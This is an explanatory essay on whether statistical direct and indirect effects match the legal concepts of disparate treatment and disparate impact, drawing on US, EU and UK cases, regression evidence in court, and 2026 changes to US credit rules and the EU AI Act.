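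Such a test is easy to run when the decision-maker is software. A researcher could change the name in one set of runs, the neighbourhood in another and membership of a cultural society in a third, with a neutral change of the same length as a baseline. If the three signals lowered the score by 3.8, 4.0 and 4.3 points, a single figure of about 4 would describe the model's response to race reasonably well. If they lowered it by 0, 1 and 11 points, the average of 4 would describe none of them, and the researcher should report each signal separately.

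## What the law asks that the statistics do not answer

The legal definitions of disparate treatment and disparate impact, the two main kinds of unlawful discrimination, don't support matching them to the direct and indirect effects. Rajamanickam does so for the New York mortgages, equating the direct effect with disparate treatment and the indirect effect with disparate impact, and describes the match as notably precise.

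### The legal definitions

In US law, disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected attribute. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court called proof of a discriminatory motive critical, though courts can sometimes infer it from the difference in treatment. The motive need not be hostile. Los Angeles required female employees to pay more into its pension fund than men because women live longer on average. The average was accurate, but the Court ruled against the city in 1978 because the city had based each woman's contribution on her sex. By that reasoning, a hospital whose staff fill gaps in a file with group averages treats people differently by group, even if the averages are right.

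Disparate impact means that a neutral rule disadvantages one group disproportionately and lacks an adequate justification. It does not require intent. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory purpose behind its diploma requirement.

Under the EU's race equality directive of 2000, direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Britain's Equality Act 2010 contains similar definitions.

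### Where the match fails

Four of the invented cases show the problem:

| Case | Direct effect in the records | Claim that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital gives lower priority to people with a home nurse, which the data don't record | Yes | Disparate impact |
| Lender adopts a requirement in order to keep Black applicants out, and the data record it | None | Disparate treatment |
| Startup favours young men and older women equally | None on average | Disparate treatment |
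| Lender decides on age alone, and Black applicants are younger | None, and no indirect effect either | Disparate impact |

Rajamanickam describes the whole direct effect as behaviour that financial risk can't justify, even though that effect includes the influence of unrecorded financial factors. The error matters because, as Rajamanickam notes, a lender can't defend disparate treatment by showing that its business needs it. Plečko and Bareinboim also write that the natural direct effect measures direct discrimination, but their model assumes no hidden confounding.

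A mediation analysis can also find no direct effect where the law finds direct discrimination. Eastleigh's council let people of state pension age swim free. The pension age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so a 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. If an analyst treats pension status as a mediator, the direct effect of sex is zero, because everyone with the same status pays the same price. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the House of Lords found direct discrimination regardless of the council's good intentions, because the man would have swum free had he been a woman.

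The same facts can sometimes support a claim of either direct or indirect discrimination. A Bulgarian electricity company put its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, where residents couldn't read them, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. In the *CHEZ* judgment of 2015, the EU's Court of Justice held that this was direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons connected with the residents' ethnic origin. If it had not, the practice could still be indirect discrimination. With the district as a mediator, the direct effect of ethnicity is zero in both cases, so a court would need other evidence of the company's reasons, such as internal documents or managers' statements.

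### The effect of a rule

The indirect effect is a poor match for disparate impact because it measures an effect of changing the attribute, while a court hearing a disparate-impact claim considers the effect of the rule. Xiang points out in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* that anti-discrimination law already relies on causal ideas. In *Texas v. Inclusive Communities* (2015), for example, the Supreme Court required "robust causality" between a policy and the disparity. But this doesn't require race to have caused the factor that the policy uses.

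In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic minority staff passed a promotion test at about 40% of the rate of White staff, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the staff didn't have to explain the difference. Their claim could proceed even if an analyst couldn't tell whether ethnicity had caused the lower pass rate or shared a cause with it, and so couldn't separate an indirect effect from confounding.

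The credit-score lender shows how far the two quantities can differ. It refuses 27% of Black applicants and 12% of White applicants, and the indirect effect accounts for the whole 15-point gap. Suppose the lender could instead judge risk from bank-account histories, with no more defaults. The histories place 40% of Black applicants and 25% of White applicants in a high-risk class, and the lender refuses 52% of that class and 2% of everyone else. It would then refuse 22% of Black applicants and 14.5% of White applicants, a gap of 7.5 points, so the credit-score rule adds 7.5 points compared with this alternative. Splitting the original 15 points into direct and indirect effects would not reveal this difference, because it depends on a rule the lender never used.

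### Who has to justify the rule

Such alternatives matter in court. Under Title VII, the main US law on employment discrimination, a disparate-impact case has three stages:

1. The employee shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The employee can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

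Rajamanickam writes that a lender must show that no such alternative exists, which assigns the third-stage burden to the wrong party. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the federal rules on credit discrimination, quotes a 1976 Senate report. According to that report, courts should take their guidance on burdens of proof from *Griggs* and another employment case, *Albemarle Paper v. Moody*. In *Albemarle*, the complaining party had to show the alternative.

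In Europe the decision-maker has to prove that a rule is justified. Plečko and Bareinboim note that some rulings of the Court of Justice have accepted a large enough loss of accuracy from dropping a rule as a reason to keep it.

The burden of proof can also shift in cases of direct discrimination. In an ordinary US disparate-treatment case, the employer only has to offer a lawful reason, and the employee must then prove that it is a pretext. Under the EU directives and the British Act, once the claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the respondent must prove that there was none. In the *Danfoss* case (1989), women at a Danish company earned 6.85% less than men on average, and employees couldn't tell how the company set their pay. The Court of Justice held that the company had to prove that its pay system did not discriminate. This partly addresses the worry that institutions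 could protect themselves by keeping poor records.

### Regressions with missing variables

Judges often see incomplete regressions. The *Reference Guide on Multiple Regression*, written for US federal judges, lists sex and race discrimination among the most frequent subjects of regression evidence in court.

The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), about Black employees of North Carolina's agricultural extension service. In their regression, Black employees earned $331 less in 1974 than white employees with the same job title, education and length of service. The appeals court rejected the regression, partly because it omitted other factors that could affect pay. The Supreme Court held that this was a mistake because a missing variable normally makes a regression weaker evidence but still admissible, though some regressions are too incomplete to be useful.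 The employees had to show that discrimination was more likely than not, which is a lower standard than scientific certainty.

The appeals court had also disregarded the statistics because the pay gap began before Title VII covered public employers. The Supreme Court rejected that reason too, because salaries set under segregation were still producing unequal pay every month.

Later courts have required defendants to do more than list the factors a regression omits. In *Sobel v. Yeshiva Univ.* (1988), a federal appeals court held that an employer who challenges a regression must show that including those factors would weaken the evidence of a disparity. A hospital making such a challenge would have to show, for instance, that more people in group 1 have home nurses and that having one lowers an applicant's priority.

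In a dispute about Black special agents at the US Drug Enforcement Administration, the government petitioned the Supreme Court. In the petition, published by the U.S. Department of Justice, it objected that the trial court had relied on a 16% lower chance of Black agents starting at a higher grade without considering whether they were as likely to have the specialised experience that the grade required. The trial court had rejected the government's criticisms of the regression because they were "never empirically based". The appeals court agreed that the agency had discriminated. It added that an employer who explains a disparity by a particular requirement may then have to prove that the requirement is necessary.

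An employer who explains part of a gap with a mediator moves that part, in statistical terms, from the direct effect to the indirect effect, and then has to defend the mediator. This seems a sensible way to treat a residual, because it gives the employer a fair chance to explain the gap without letting the explanation automatically end the case. This approach works only where the law recognises disparate impact.

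### What significance adds

Statistical significance helps to exclude one explanation, chance. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about the selection of grand jurors, the Supreme Court wrote that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. Two standard deviations correspond roughly to the usual 5% threshold, which courts use as a guide.

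A statistically significant average difference doesn't establish what happened to one person. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court considered a study of Georgia death sentences which found that, after adjustment for 39 non-racial factors, the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was White. The Court assumed that the study was sound but upheld the sentence, because the figures didn't prove that anyone had acted with a discriminatory purpose in McCleskey's own case. McCleskey was bringing a constitutional challenge to a criminal sentence, and courts give statistics more weight in employment cases, especially in claims that an employer discriminated routinely.

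### US credit rules in December 2026

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to end disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". An order can't repeal a statute, but it can change what agencies enforce and how they interpret the law.

The largest change for lending is the CFPB's new version of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the old version, a neutral practice with a disproportionate effect could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably meet as well. The CFPB had earlier endorsed evidence of such an effect as one of three ways to prove lending discrimination. The new version, in force since 21 July 2026, covers neutral practices only if a lender designs or applies them as proxies, intending to help or harm a group. A lender who adopts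 a credit-score requirement to keep Black applicants out therefore still breaks the rule, but a lender who adopts one without intending to help or harm a group does not, even if it disproportionately excludes Black applicants.

The CFPB bases this on the wording of the statute. Title VII covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" an employee, and the Fair Housing Act covers those that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The credit act has no such phrase and only prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race and other attributes. Opponents reply that House and Senate reports supported an effects test when Congress expanded the act in 1976. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the act permits claims based on effects. Two appeals courts have allowed these claims with little analysis, and two have assumed without deciding that the act permits them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig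 considers it unclear whether courts will accept the new interpretation (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026).

The CFPB is concerned that lenders who fear disparate-impact claims will take race into account when designing their policies. Its critics argue that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. Their argument is strong for models with hundreds of inputs, because it may be that no one chose any of them with race in mind. The CFPB responds that Congress chose the act's limits.

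Industry groups asked the CFPB to declare that a statistical imbalance alone can't prove disparate treatment. The CFPB declined and left the question to the courts. Lawyers may therefore rely more on direct effects, so misinterpreting them could have more serious consequences.

Unlike credit-card companies, mortgage lenders must also comply with the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that this act allows disparate-impact claims, and a CFPB rule can't change that. Rajamanickam's March 2026 study relies on the credit act for both halves of its match.

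Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims. But New Jersey has introduced a new disparate-impact rule. The Mortgage Bankers Association, which is suing to block it, argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). In September, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance that civil rights protections remain enforceable in areas including lending and healthcare (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

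On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the CFPB's changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). This was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

Analysts will also have less data on small-business loans, because a separate rule of May 2026 removed prices and reasons for refusal from the information that lenders must report (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*).

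### Health tools and the EU's AI Act

The US health department's 2024 rule bars hospitals and other providers that receive federal funds from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", which include simple flowcharts as well as software. Since 1 May 2025, these providers have also had to make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools that use inputs such as race or sex and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A tool can pass such a search and still disadvantage one group, as the software that predicted costs showed.

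Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, software is high-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness or if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare. Developers must examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Act originally required these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

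The Act doesn't tie bias to any particular statistical effect, so a developer can't meet the duty just by reporting a direct effect of zero. It does allow developers to process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards, when they need it to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems. This matters because many European lenders don't record ethnicity, and an analyst can't estimate any of these effects without that data.
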